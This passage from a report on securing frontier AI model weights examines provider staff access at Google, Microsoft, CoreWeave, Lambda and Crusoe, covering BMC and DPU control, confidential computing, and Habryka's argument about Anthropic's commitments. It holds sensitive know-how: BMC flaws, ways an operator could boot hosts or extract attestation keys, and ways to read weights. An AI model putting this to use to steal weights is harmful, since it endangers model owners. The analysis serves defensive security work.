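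Google allows unilateral SSH only during a lockout, when a failure has shut its staff out of the systems they need to repair. It generates the keys for this through a separate, auditable process and stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware. Google does not say who can access that hardware, or whether one person can do so alone. If fetching a key takes two people, the exception is much narrower, because no one could get emergency access alone.

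Approval systems can also fail without a full lockout. In the fallback that Czapiński and Wolafka described in 2019, the engineer would contact the people who run the approval service or make the change alone with a written reason, which would probably alert the security team. If the proxy itself was down, the engineer could ask for temporary membership of the old privileged groups. An attacker who disabled the approval service might therefore have found an easier way in. Google's later rule for foundational services closes this gap for those services, but it requires an approval route that keeps working when other systems fail.

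Barrett and colleagues would allow the emergency route only from particular rooms with extra physical security, and would test it regularly. Beekley and Bird's team practises using its emergency route, since people get bad at procedures they rarely follow. Another team at Google asks for an explanation every time someone uses theirs.

### Microsoft's temporary access and Customer Lockbox

Microsoft's engineers likewise have no standing access to customers' content, and Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview* describes how they obtain it. Before requesting access, they must pass screening, complete training and get a manager's approval, and Microsoft screens them again every two years. They submit requests through an internal tool called Lockbox, which automatically rejects any outside the engineer's remit and passes the rest to an authorised reviewer. Lockbox grants only the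 privileges needed for the task and revokes them when the approved time runs out. The engineers connect from special workstations with locked-down USB ports, which makes it harder to carry data away.

Microsoft says only that a request on Azure, its cloud platform, "might" also need an internal approver, depending on the rule that applies. Its documentation therefore leaves it unclear how often a second person has to agree.

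Customers can add their own approver. If a customer has turned on Customer Lockbox and a request involves direct access to its data, Microsoft emails the people the customer has designated. They can read the support ticket behind the request before approving or denying it. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access. The service covers Azure's virtual machines, so an AI company that rents them could deny an engineer's request for access.

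An AI company is a better approver than the engineer's colleague in one respect, because it has a strong reason to protect its weights and doesn't report to anyone at Microsoft. It still relies on Microsoft to describe the request honestly and to enforce a refusal. The customer also may not own the weights. Customer Lockbox covers Azure's OpenAI service, but a business that uses the service to process documents would presumably be approving access only to its own data, not to the model.

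Microsoft also lists situations that do not trigger a Customer Lockbox request for the customer's approval: emergencies such as a major outage or a security incident, external legal demands, and times when an engineer comes across customer data by accident, for example while capturing network traffic to find a fault. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an outside analysis, considers the tool useful for sensitive data but notes the same emergency and legal exceptions. Google sells a comparable option called Access Approval. During an outage, Google's engineers can reach the data without the customer's approval, though supported services show the customer a log of the access.

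### Digital escorts, or approvers who cannot judge

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a Microsoft arrangement in which the second person often could not tell what they were letting through. The US Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft wanted its engineers around the world, including in China, to maintain the department's cloud systems, so for nearly a decade it relied on "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances who were often hired by staffing companies.

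An engineer in China would file a ticket, meet an escort on a video call, briefly describe the job and send the escort the commands. The escort would paste the commands into the government's system. The engineer never had a login, and two people took part in every action.

Insight Global, one of the contractors, advertised an escort job that started at $18 an hour and required a clearance, but technical skills were only "highly preferred". The company's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's engineers in China. One escort told ProPublica that the team had to trust the engineers to mean no harm, because "we really can't tell". Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, said escorts would not know if a script with an innocent name did something malicious. Federal guidelines for maintenance on government premises had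 recommended that escorts be technically qualified.

Microsoft replied that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that it trained escorts specifically in protecting data and in the commands they used. It also said that an employee in the United States reviewed requests through Lockbox, but would not explain how that review worked. Erickson said that an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and that the escort's presence provided a recording and a witness.

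ProPublica reported that Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud within days of the report. In August, Microsoft still maintained that it had "tightly monitored" the escorted sessions. A law signed in December 2025 bars people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to these systems. ProPublica did not identify any attack that came through an escort. The Pentagon opened an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security, but in December it did not answer ProPublica's question about the investigation's status.

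The episode is a harsh test of two-person control. The escorts had the access that the engineers lacked but didn't know enough to use it themselves, so in practice the engineer decided alone. Google's approvers usually work on the same systems as the people who ask them, and can understand the command they are approving. Even on an expert team, though, the requester could end up deciding alone if the script is long and the approver is busy, which is a reason to prefer Google's narrow commands to free-form ones.

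Barring engineers in China reduces the number of people whom a hostile government could press to exploit this weakness, but it does not help escorts understand the scripts that engineers elsewhere send them. Microsoft would not tell ProPublica whether it would keep using escorts. In *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations*, Microsoft promises European customers a service called Data Guardian, in which staff who live in Europe control remote access by engineers elsewhere. Whether this works better than escorts will depend largely on how well those staff know the systems.

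The Pentagon left open the possibility that escorted foreign engineers could support its infrastructure with "view-only" access, according to ProPublica. This would make sabotage harder, and an engineer watching a shared screen could not copy terabytes of weights from it. But the engineer could still read a password or an encryption key that would let someone else copy them.

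## Why bare-metal GPU clouds keep access to the hardware

Google and Microsoft control the software on their hosts, so they can require approval for the commands their staff send to it. A bare-metal GPU cloud gives the tenant far more control of the host but keeps control of the BMC and the DPU. GPU clouds promote this arrangement largely for its performance, but there is also a good security argument for it.

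Some of the best-known AI companies rent from these providers. OpenAI signed a contract with CoreWeave in March 2025, and Meta signed one that September. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would build data centres in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, another GPU cloud. Lambda, a third, lists unnamed "frontier labs" among its customers. When companies announce such deals, they rarely explain who can log in to the machines, so most of the evidence comes from the providers' technical documentation, which describes the standard product. A large AI company may have negotiated stricter terms.

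### The case for renting out whole machines

A hypervisor uses some of the host's resources and adds a layer of software between the tenant's programs and the GPUs. CoreWeave says the benefits of running without one include faster access to data, lower latency and more detailed logs from the host. According to Lambda, customers such as quantitative traders want hardware that behaves predictably and firmware they can control directly. Others run models on sensitive data and want nothing between themselves and the machine.

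Tenants also gain some security, because a host without a hypervisor runs less provider code that could leak the weights. Each machine has only one tenant, so a software flaw cannot expose the weights to another tenant on the same host.

But the provider will later rent the same machine to someone else. A tenant who could rewrite the BMC's firmware could leave behind code that spies on the next tenant, possibly a competitor. A tenant who could reprogram the DPU could try to reach other tenants' networks. The provider therefore has to prevent tenants from controlling either component. Lambda runs its DPUs in what NVIDIA calls zero-trust mode. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with VPC OVN DPU service* (2025) explains that in this mode the DPU appears to the host as an ordinary network card, and the host cannot access the DPU's management functions. An attacker who gains root on the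 host still cannot switch off the network boundaries that the DPU enforces.

Control of the BMC can also replace a login to the host. It lets a provider monitor and restart a machine without running its own software in the tenant's operating system. Lambda uses it for monitoring, alerts and repairs. Without it, a provider would need an account on the host or have to rely on the tenant's description of a fault.

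This "zero trust" design assumes that the tenant may be hostile and that the provider is honest, so it doesn't limit what the provider's own staff do with the BMC and the DPU. AWS restricts its staff even on bare-metal instances, but it built its own cards and chips to do so, while Lambda relies on components that it says every modern NVIDIA GPU server already contains.

### Who holds what at three providers

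CoreWeave, Lambda and Crusoe have published enough about their systems for a rough comparison. *From the rack to ready*, by Crusoe employees Akesson and Panchasara (2026), is the source for the information about Crusoe.

| | Host's operating system | BMC | DPU | Cluster control software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave (Kubernetes service) | CoreWeave supplies it; staff can obtain root | CoreWeave | CoreWeave | CoreWeave |
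| Lambda (Bare Metal Instances) | Tenant controls it; staff logins unknown | Lambda | Lambda | Tenant can use its own |
| Crusoe | Crusoe installs a hypervisor; staff logins unknown | Crusoe | Crusoe | Unknown |

CoreWeave documents staff logins most clearly. Its main product is a service built on Kubernetes, software that assigns a customer's programs to machines. CoreWeave's *Support access management* explains that employees may need to open an SSH session on a tenant's physical servers, for example to diagnose a network fault. They typically log in as a user with sudo, which lets them run commands as root and so reach any weights in the host's memory.

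Tenants can turn on a feature that requires their approval for these logins. A CoreWeave employee must then state which server and permissions they need and why, and someone designated by the tenant approves or denies the request. A request expires if no one answers within two hours. Approval gives the employee eight hours of access, after which CoreWeave ends the session. The employee must also connect from a company-monitored device on CoreWeave's corporate network.

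This gives an AI company more say than Google's internal approvals would, but it has several gaps. The approver agrees to a session without seeing the commands in advance. Tenants can receive a live feed of requests and approvals, but CoreWeave supplies the record of what its employee typed only on request, within 24 hours, and by then a thief could have finished copying even a very large model. If the approval system is down and CoreWeave needs immediate access, it asks for written approval by Slack or email, so an attacker who had taken over an approver's Slack account might be able to give it. CoreWeave also does not count time spent waiting for approval as downtime under its service guarantees, which gives tenants a reason to approve quickly.

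The feature is off unless the tenant asks for it. CoreWeave does not say who approves an employee's request when it is off, or whether anyone has to. More generally, CoreWeave says in its description of who manages what that it accesses customers' data "only as needed for critical operations". CoreWeave thus promises to limit when its staff use their access, whereas AWS claims that its staff have none.

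Employees can also ask for access to the tenant's Kubernetes cluster. CoreWeave offers them a read-only role without access to stored secrets, and a "super-admin" role with full control. A person with full control of a Kubernetes cluster can usually start a privileged program on any of its hosts, so a tenant who approves the super-admin role may be granting more access than by approving one SSH session.

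A tenant who refuses every request still depends on CoreWeave's software. CoreWeave manages the operating system image and GPU drivers on its nodes and runs each cluster's control software. Tenants choose when to install a new image or driver, but CoreWeave moves them off versions that have reached end of life. As on AWS, the security of the weights therefore depends heavily on how the provider reviews and releases its own code.

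CoreWeave's *Nimbus* places half of the company's management software on the DPU, below the operating system. The other half is a controller in CoreWeave's management cluster that responds to events such as firmware upgrades and hardware checks. Nimbus confirms that each node has joined the right customer's cluster and private networks, and it can run the firewall and encryption on the DPU. The controller could presumably also move a node to a different network, and CoreWeave does not list the DPU or the BMC among the systems whose access tenants can approve. Some nodes may also lack this protection, because CoreWeave describes Nimbus as part of the DPU attached to each of its nodes but refers only to "supported Nodes" in its security overview.

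When tenants rent CoreWeave machines without its Kubernetes service, CoreWeave promises in *Node lifecycle* to upgrade the BMC and other firmware automatically at first delivery. CoreWeave does not say who controls the BMC after that.

Lambda gives tenants direct access to the processor, memory, GPUs and disk. The company does not mention a staff account on the host, and a tenant who controls the operating system could presumably delete one. However, the host starts from a disk that Lambda's DPU emulates, and the DPU also manages storage volumes. Anyone who controlled the DPU might be able to change the tenant's operating system before the host loaded it. Lambda also gives tenants access to the TPM, a chip that records which software a machine has started, so a tenant who checks these records might notice the change.

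Crusoe is an exception to the bare-metal pattern. Akesson and Panchasara describe how it turns each new machine into a hypervisor host, so Crusoe also controls the layer above the hardware, much as a traditional cloud provider does. They do not discuss whether any operator has root while a tenant is using the machine.

Job advertisements offer weaker evidence. In *Bare Metal Support Engineer*, CoreWeave seeks engineers with command-line Linux skills and hands-on experience of firmware updates. These engineers debug firmware, drivers and hardware around the clock and direct the technicians who work on the machines. They would plausibly use a BMC every day and sometimes log in to a host. But the advertisement doesn't mention BMCs or host logins, and some of this work needs only logs that CoreWeave has already collected.

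### What a person can do with a BMC

Someone who controls a host's BMC but has no account on the host can still choose which software it starts. Providers routinely use BMCs this way. Crusoe's provisioning system has the BMC boot the host once from the network, which loads a temporary operating system into memory. Akesson and Panchasara say that Crusoe uses this temporary system to install firmware and test faulty machines, and that the tests do not touch the operating system on the disk.

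An operator could misuse the same ability to start a tenant's host in an environment where the operator has root. The restart would clear the weights from memory, but the operator could read an unencrypted copy from a drive, or alter the tenant's operating system to leak the weights later. Encrypting the drive prevents the operator from reading that copy if the tenant keeps the key elsewhere, and makes altering the operating system much harder. CoreWeave describes its nodes as stateless, with no local data storage, but its storage cache places copies of tenants' files on the hosts' drives.

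The BMC also provides a serial console, a text-only connection that works like a keyboard and screen attached to the machine. NVIDIA Infra Controller (NICo), the company's management software for GPU clouds, stays connected to every host's console and logs what appears there. According to NVIDIA's *Overview*, both the tenant and the site's administrators can use the console. They normally still need an operating system password to log in, so console access alone does not give them root access. But if the tenant's software prints a password or key to the console during startup, the provider's logs will contain it.

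Whether a BMC can read a running host's main memory depends on how the manufacturer connected it to the board, and a large model's weights are mostly in the GPUs' own memory. Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, warns in its *July 2 Advisory* that BMC firmware has "full access to system resources", which is too strong as a general rule.

An operator can use BMCs remotely on many machines, so it matters how the provider stores the BMC passwords. DPUs have BMCs too, and in its 2025 deployment guide NVIDIA tells administrators to set the same root password on all the DPUs that its framework manages. Anyone who learned that password and could reach the management network could log in to all of them. NVIDIA's *What is NICo?* explains that NICo manages separate credentials for each device. This is safer as long as few people can read the store that holds them.

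### Flaws in BMC firmware

A person may not need a password to get into a server's baseboard management controller (BMC). In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC firmware, that let remote attackers bypass the login. In June, CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, it was the first BMC flaw on that list.

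In July 2026, Plumb (2026) reported in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* that researchers had found over 36,000 BMCs on the open internet with a flaw known for 13 years. In August, the security company runZero announced more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo and other manufacturers. Its scans found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. In September, runZero disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, a widely used open-source firmware. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) describes ways to bypass its login and gain higher privileges.

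These counts include servers of every kind, and a competent GPU cloud does not connect its BMCs to the internet. But its own staff, or an attacker using their accounts, may already be on the private network where the BMCs are. A login bypass would let them control a BMC they have no permission to use. More people may therefore be able to take over a host than just the employees who hold BMC passwords.

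Official advice mostly covers patching and isolation. For the MegaRAC flaw, NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* instructs users to apply the manufacturer's fixes or, if there are none, to stop using the product. In joint guidance, CISA and the NSA also tell administrators to change default passwords and put BMCs on a separate network.

NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management* makes similar demands of companies that build AI clouds. It requires a restricted network for BMCs, closed to the internet and to ordinary office networks. Administrators can enter this network only through a single hardened server, which gives the provider one place to watch them. Every administrative interface needs multi-factor authentication. The provider must keep audit logs for at least 30 days, which is a short time for investigating an insider who may have acted months earlier. The requirements do not include a second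 person's approval for using a BMC.

NICo alone does not guarantee the network separation. It blocks the direct connection between the host's operating system and its BMC on machines that support this. But NVIDIA's *FAQs* warn that in one supported layout the BMC and the host share a network, and the provider has to add its own barriers between them.

### How far NVIDIA's controller replaces staff

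NICo could remove many of the reasons for staff to use BMCs and DPUs by hand. It is open-source software that a GPU cloud runs in its own data centre, below Kubernetes. NVIDIA says one of its design principles is that a machine, once in its rack, should become ready for use "with no human intervention". CoreWeave automates similar work with Nimbus and other software, and Crusoe has built its own system.

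NVIDIA's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle* describes what happens to a host after a technician plugs it in. NICo finds the BMC on the management network, lists the machine's parts and identifies the host's DPU. It checks that no parts are missing, tests the hardware, updates the firmware and installs the DPU's software. It quarantines any host that it cannot bring up to date.

Before a tenant arrives, NICo sets up separate networks for that tenant, including the fast links between GPUs, and locks the startup firmware settings. It then starts the tenant's chosen operating system and does not manage the host's software after that. It monitors the machine's health through the BMC and the DPU, and updates BMC and startup firmware only when the host has no tenant. None of this requires a provider account on the tenant's operating system.

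When the tenant leaves, NICo restarts the host into a temporary environment and moves it off the tenant's networks. It erases the drives and resets the InfiniBand network devices, then checks the inventory. NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* states that if erasing a host's main drives fails, the host cannot return to the pool automatically, though an administrator can approve an exception.

NICo checks a setting that requests a firmware overwrite of main memory, but it does not inspect the memory afterward. NVIDIA notes that some sites also drain all power from the machine by hand. The company's requirements for AI clouds include wiping GPU memory. This does not appear as a separate step in NICo's cleanup, though the restarts may clear that memory. The controller can use attestation to check the software a host has started, but NVIDIA leaves this off by default.

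Crusoe has published figures on how much manual work such automation saves. With its previous tool, about 70% of attempts to set up a GPU machine needed a retry, a person's help or both. In a recent deployment of 741 machines, the new system brought 730 online, and the other 11 had hardware faults. The comparison somewhat favors the new system, because Akesson and Panchasara compare one deployment of a single machine type with the old tool's record on every type, but the fall from roughly 70% to 1.5% is too large for that difference to explain fully.

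Crusoe's account also leaves unclear whether Crusoe wipes every machine between tenants. Step 11 of its 14-step process erases the previous tenant's data by discarding the drive's encryption key, but Akesson and Panchasara say that the system skips steps 4 to 11 when a machine's firmware is already current. Taken literally, this would leave the old data in place on exactly the machines that pass from one tenant to the next. Akesson and Panchasara also say that the operating system goes onto an erased disk, so the step numbers are probably imprecise, but a tenant should ask Crusoe whether it ever skips the wipe.

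People still have to step in when automation fails. If a host gets stuck and NICo cannot repair it, administrators follow written procedures, and NVIDIA suggests logging in to the DPU over SSH to "poke around" if the cause is not obvious. Administrators can also force the controller to delete its record of a host. NVIDIA's *Force Deleting and Rebuilding Hosts* warns that this skips the cleanup and could leave a tenant's operating system running, so the administrator has to make sure that it isn't.

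NICo therefore reduces how often staff need the hardware controls, but staff can still use them. Its web interface lets administrators switch a host off, reset its BMC and change what the host boots from. NVIDIA says the interface also lets them make other changes to a BMC "in a peer-reviewed and auditable fashion", but it does not say that power and startup commands need the same review. If those commands did need review, a GPU cloud could have something close to Google's two-person rule for its hardware without designing its own chips the way AWS did. The cloud would also have to block other access to the BMCs and DPUs, including direct logins, and prevent its own engineers from changing the controller's code without review.

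## The case for encrypting weights against the operator

With confidential computing, an engineer could log in as root, open the BMC's console or reinstall the operating system, and still find only encrypted weights.

Encrypting weights against the operator would suit GPU clouds, whose staff could keep their hardware controls. It would also suit an AI company that rents from several providers, because the company would depend less on each provider's hiring, approvals and code review. The company would instead have to trust the chipmakers and whoever wrote the code that decrypts the weights.

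RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report, including security staff from leading AI companies and government. They broadly saw confidential computing as a strategic next step that was not yet ready for production. A year later, Pattern Labs and Anthropic described what running a model this way would require. They assumed the attacker already controls every machine and network outside the protected area, whether by hacking the provider or by working there.

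Privacy gives AI companies a second reason to build such systems. The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* points out that one protected boundary can cover both users' queries and the weights, so a thief would have to break through it to get either. The post gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027.

### How the key reaches the weights

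The protected area is called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. On recent Intel and AMD server processors, it can hold a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never have. It also detects tampering with the memory and disables debugging features that could reveal the contents. Hardware has to do this because an operator with root access could load software to bypass a software-only protection.

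A new enclave contains no secrets. The owner of the weights sends it the key only after the hardware has shown what is running inside. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, gives a worked example on one of Microsoft's Intel-based virtual machines. The example uses no GPU, but the sequence for a large model would be much the same.

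1. The owner encrypts the weights before uploading them and keeps the key in a separate key service. The encrypted file can then sit in ordinary cloud storage.

2. The provider starts the virtual machine. The hardware measures it by computing a hash, a short fingerprint, of the firmware and software that load.

3. A program inside the machine creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The processor puts the public key and the measurements into a report, then signs the report with a key rooted in the chip, for which the manufacturer vouches.

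4. A verifier checks the signature and the measurements. In the NIST example the verifier is a service run by Intel. The key service compares the result with the owner's policy, which can require a particular version of the program and up-to-date firmware.

5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the key to the weights with the public key from the report and sends it back. The provider's network carries the message, but nobody there can open it.

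6. The program opens the message with its private key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

If an operator starts altered software, the measurements change and the host does not receive the decryption key. The operator also cannot substitute a different public key, because the hardware has signed the original. The signed report therefore shows that the public key belongs to a genuine host. AWS does not explain how it establishes this for its encrypted disks.

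A GPU needs its own protection because it holds the weights most of the time. An NVIDIA GPU starts in a confidential mode, produces its own signed report and sets up an encrypted connection to the virtual machine. The processor's enclave decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again before sending them to the GPU.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which only the accelerator can obtain the key. The main processor would pass along data it could not read, so it would not need its own enclave. A third option is to attach an accelerator without these features to the processor's enclave. They warn that this is not fully secure, because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted.

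### Who holds the key and who writes the code

The easiest place to keep the key is the provider's own key management service, which may already be able to check an enclave's report. But the provider runs that service and could bypass its rules, which is the problem encryption was meant to solve. An attacker who took over the tenant's administrator account could also edit the policy to grant themselves the right to decrypt.

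An owner can instead run the key service on its own machine elsewhere. The provider can then no longer change the rules, but the owner has to protect the keys and check the hardware's reports correctly, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider both tasks difficult to engineer. The key service could also run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, but it is awkward because some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key.

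Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline for especially dangerous models and connecting it only when a host has to load the weights. This gives an attacker fewer opportunities to request the key, but someone has to be available to connect the service whenever a host restarts, at any hour.

The program inside the enclave must handle the decrypted weights, so it could leak them. If the provider compiled it, the owner cannot rule out that the provider added code to leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want both the owner and the provider to be able to read the source code, compile it separately, and confirm that they get an identical program. They also recommend a small, generic program that loads any model and rarely changes.

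Approvals have to expire as well. Suppose the owner finds a flaw in version 3 of the program and moves to version 4. If the key service still accepts version 3, an operator can start the old version, let it fetch the key, and then exploit the flaw.

### What an operator can still do

A hostile operator with root access and control of the BMC cannot use them to read the weights directly, but can still switch the host off or delete the virtual machine. When the machine restarts, it no longer has the key and must pass attestation again to get it, so repeated restarts could keep a model offline.

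Without decrypting anything, the operator can also estimate the model's parameter count fairly well from the size of the encrypted file. The volume and timing of network traffic reveal when the model is busy and roughly how long its answers are. The operator can copy the encrypted weights too, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief might store them until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

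The enclave depends on the host for every connection, so the operator can also attack more actively, by intercepting these connections or sending malformed data. If a bug in the enclave's software let the operator use such data to take control of it, the operator's code would run beside the decrypted weights.

Operators can also leave a host unpatched. Bartock and colleagues repeatedly state that the protection depends on the owner having verified that the platform is patched and correctly configured. A key service can refuse to give the key to a machine with outdated firmware. But a job that already has the key could continue for weeks on a processor with a newly discovered flaw unless the owner repeats the check. The owner can stop the job but cannot install the patch.

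### From single GPUs to whole racks

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the GPU, but not the GPU's memory. NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, is also unprotected, so GPUs have to send data through the host to exchange it securely. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the memory and NVLink.

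The next generation, Vera Rubin, extends the protection to a whole rack. Its NVL72 system encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, VentureBeat reported when NVIDIA announced it in January 2026. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing. The server maker Supermicro had already advertised confidential computing on a 72-GPU Blackwell rack, but there the protection presumably does not cover the whole rack.

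Connecting separate hosts is harder, because confidential mode on Blackwell blocks remote direct memory access to the GPUs, so the data has to pass through both hosts' main processors. A new standard called TDISP would restore the direct route by letting the GPU and the network card join the enclave, but in June 2026 the enclave company Tinfoil (2026) was still waiting for software such as the Linux kernel to support it. A model that fits in one protected rack needs these connections less.

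Cloud providers have been slow to offer the confidential computing that the chips support. In September 2025 only Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud offered confidential H100s in production, and *Confidential LLM Inference* found no cloud offering the Blackwell equivalent. By May 2026, NVIDIA (2026) listed eleven providers that were "adopting" its confidential computing, among them CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and Azure. AWS and Google were not on the list, despite Google's earlier H100 service.

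"Adopting" could mean anything from a trial to a finished product. NVIDIA says Vera Rubin racks are now running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Azure, Oracle and Nebius, but a provider can run this hardware without turning on its confidential mode.

On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, a version of its confidential computing service for companies that rent out whole machines. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) describes it as a way for developers of frontier models to run sensitive work on dedicated servers at outside clouds, including GPU clouds. Hydra Host, a smaller provider, already sells bare-metal servers with Intel's and NVIDIA's protections configured, and promises that neither its staff nor the building's operator can see inside them.

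Support for confidential computing also varies by type of chip. Google's TPU accelerators do not yet offer it, according to the blogger elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. If a developer runs one model on several types of chip, a thief needs to steal only the copy on the least protected one.

### What the encryption costs

Asad and Grunseid, two employees of Confidential.ai, published the most detailed measurements for Blackwell in June 2026, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran the same models on the same server, which had eight B200 GPUs, with confidential computing on and then off. Well-configured services that answered users' prompts lost about 1–3% of their speed. With standard software, the loss was often 30–40%.

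Most of that gap comes from how often the main processor sends instructions to the GPU, because each one takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test, the software sent about 185 instructions for each step of text generation, which lengthened a step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Engineers can bundle these instructions so that the processor sends far fewer, and copy finished tokens in the background so that the GPU doesn't have to wait. With both changes, the loss on a single GPU fell below 1% in most tests.

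Traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. Encryption reduced NVLink's bandwidth by roughly 10–18%, and the effect on a service depended on how much data its GPUs exchanged. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 3% when spread over eight GPUs and 1.5% over four. The loss was greater for short answers, because the GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt. It was 14% at 256 tokens per answer and about 1% at 2,048.

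Encryption reduced training speed by 10–13% in the standard 16-bit number format, and by 24% in one test with an 8-bit format. On a $100 million training run, a 10% loss would cost about $10 million, so a company might accept encryption for serving a model well before accepting it for training.

Loading is slower too. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers from the processor to a GPU at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, against about 52 without it. Filling one GPU's 183 gigabytes of memory would take about 18 to 52 seconds instead of under 4. That hardly matters for a service that loads its weights once and runs for days.

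Confidential.ai has a commercial interest in reporting a small slowdown, but Asad and Grunseid published the bad results along with the good ones, and others have found similar slowdowns. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* claims 98% of normal performance. A Stanford prototype in Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) added just under 1% to response times with a 32-billion-parameter model and long prompts. Asad and Grunseid tested only one host and models of up to 397 billion parameters, so the main gap in the evidence is how much a model of several trillion parameters would slow down across many hosts.

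### The dependence on the processor

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that works with AI companies on defending weights against the most capable governments. In its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) object that the Blackwell GPU cannot protect itself, because its memory isolation and its checks on code depend on the enclave in the main processor. An attacker who breaks that enclave may therefore get the weights without finding any flaw in the GPU.

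They also object that vendors of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. Academic work often excludes them too. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving facts about AI models, treats the host as fully hostile but assumes that no attacker will tap the memory connections or swap a GPU.

Research published in 2025 showed that this exclusion matters. Several teams attached equipment between a server's processor and its memory, where the data was encrypted but patterns in it could reveal secrets. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers used one such attack, TEE.fail, to extract a key that Intel's system uses to prove that a machine is genuine. On AMD's processors, the attack bypassed a defence meant to hide such patterns.

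Stealing that key could be worse than reading one host's memory, because an attacker could use it to forge a report that an ordinary computer is a protected one. The owner's key service might then send that computer the key that decrypts the weights. An outsider would still need the encrypted weights and a connection to the key service, but a dishonest operator may have both.

The chipmakers' main response is that they do not promise to stop someone who has opened the machine, though AMD has introduced mitigations for some of these weaknesses. This exclusion is reasonable if the feared attacker is a remote administrator or a hacker with stolen credentials, since neither can attach a probe. It is much less reassuring if the feared attacker is a technician whose job includes opening servers.

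*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* also describes an attack that used software alone, without physical access, to extract a root secret from AMD's older Milan processors. The chip uses this secret to derive the key that signs its reports. An owner that learns of the flaw before an attacker uses it can refuse to release keys to Milan machines.

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that can block the host from accessing their memory without relying on the main processor, and that resist physical tampering where the weights are unencrypted. They also worry that an attacker could leak data by combining individually approved operations, which current designs do not prevent. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design they cite, does not require an owner to trust the processor, and it checks the sequence of tasks as well as each task. Such features take years to develop, so they urge AI companies to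 press chipmakers while the next designs can still be changed.

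## The case that the provider itself is the threat

A technician who attaches a probe to a server might be a thief working alone or might be following management's orders. AWS's hosts without a login, Google's approvals and CoreWeave's access requests all protect the weights from individual staff. But each provider's management decides how its protection works, so these controls may not protect the weights if management wants them.

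Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised this question about Anthropic in November 2025, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, set the standard that Anthropic should be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its weights, and listed "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers. Failing to meet that standard would have been serious because, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy began in 2023 with a commitment to pause developing and deploying models if Anthropic could not put the required protections in place in time.

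### Habryka's argument

Habryka's case has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at the companies that host its models.

2. Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka inferred this from the number of regions in which these companies offer Claude.

3. A senior executive at any of the three could give a team almost unlimited physical access to a machine that holds the weights. The team could alter the access logs, or redirect a new copy of Claude to a machine of its choosing. Anthropic would probably not notice, because it is unlikely to have its own cameras in these buildings or access logs that the provider cannot forge.

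4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights without much difficulty, for instance by reading them from the connection between the processor and its memory.

5. Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own commitment.

The second premise is right about the companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists all three companies' clouds as serving Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time. AWS's classified clouds run only a separate version for government customers. The number of buildings is less certain, because a region that accepts a customer's request may forward it to another.

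The third premise depends on a guess about what Anthropic can see inside these data centres. Habryka based the fourth on the long history of attacks on hardware and on the white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic about protecting weights from a hostile host. He took the paper's recommendations as a sign that Anthropic's current providers don't meet them. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the paper describes what good protection would require and doesn't record which protections any provider has.

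Habryka thought a theft was unlikely. He estimated a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and a roughly 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. The second estimate is hard to check, because a company that attempted a theft would try to hide it.

He also did not call Anthropic reckless. He said he was unsure whether good security at Anthropic would benefit the world, because companies might be less willing to race to build a model that rivals could easily steal, and outsiders could examine a stolen copy for dangers. He complained because he thought a company should follow its written commitments as worded.

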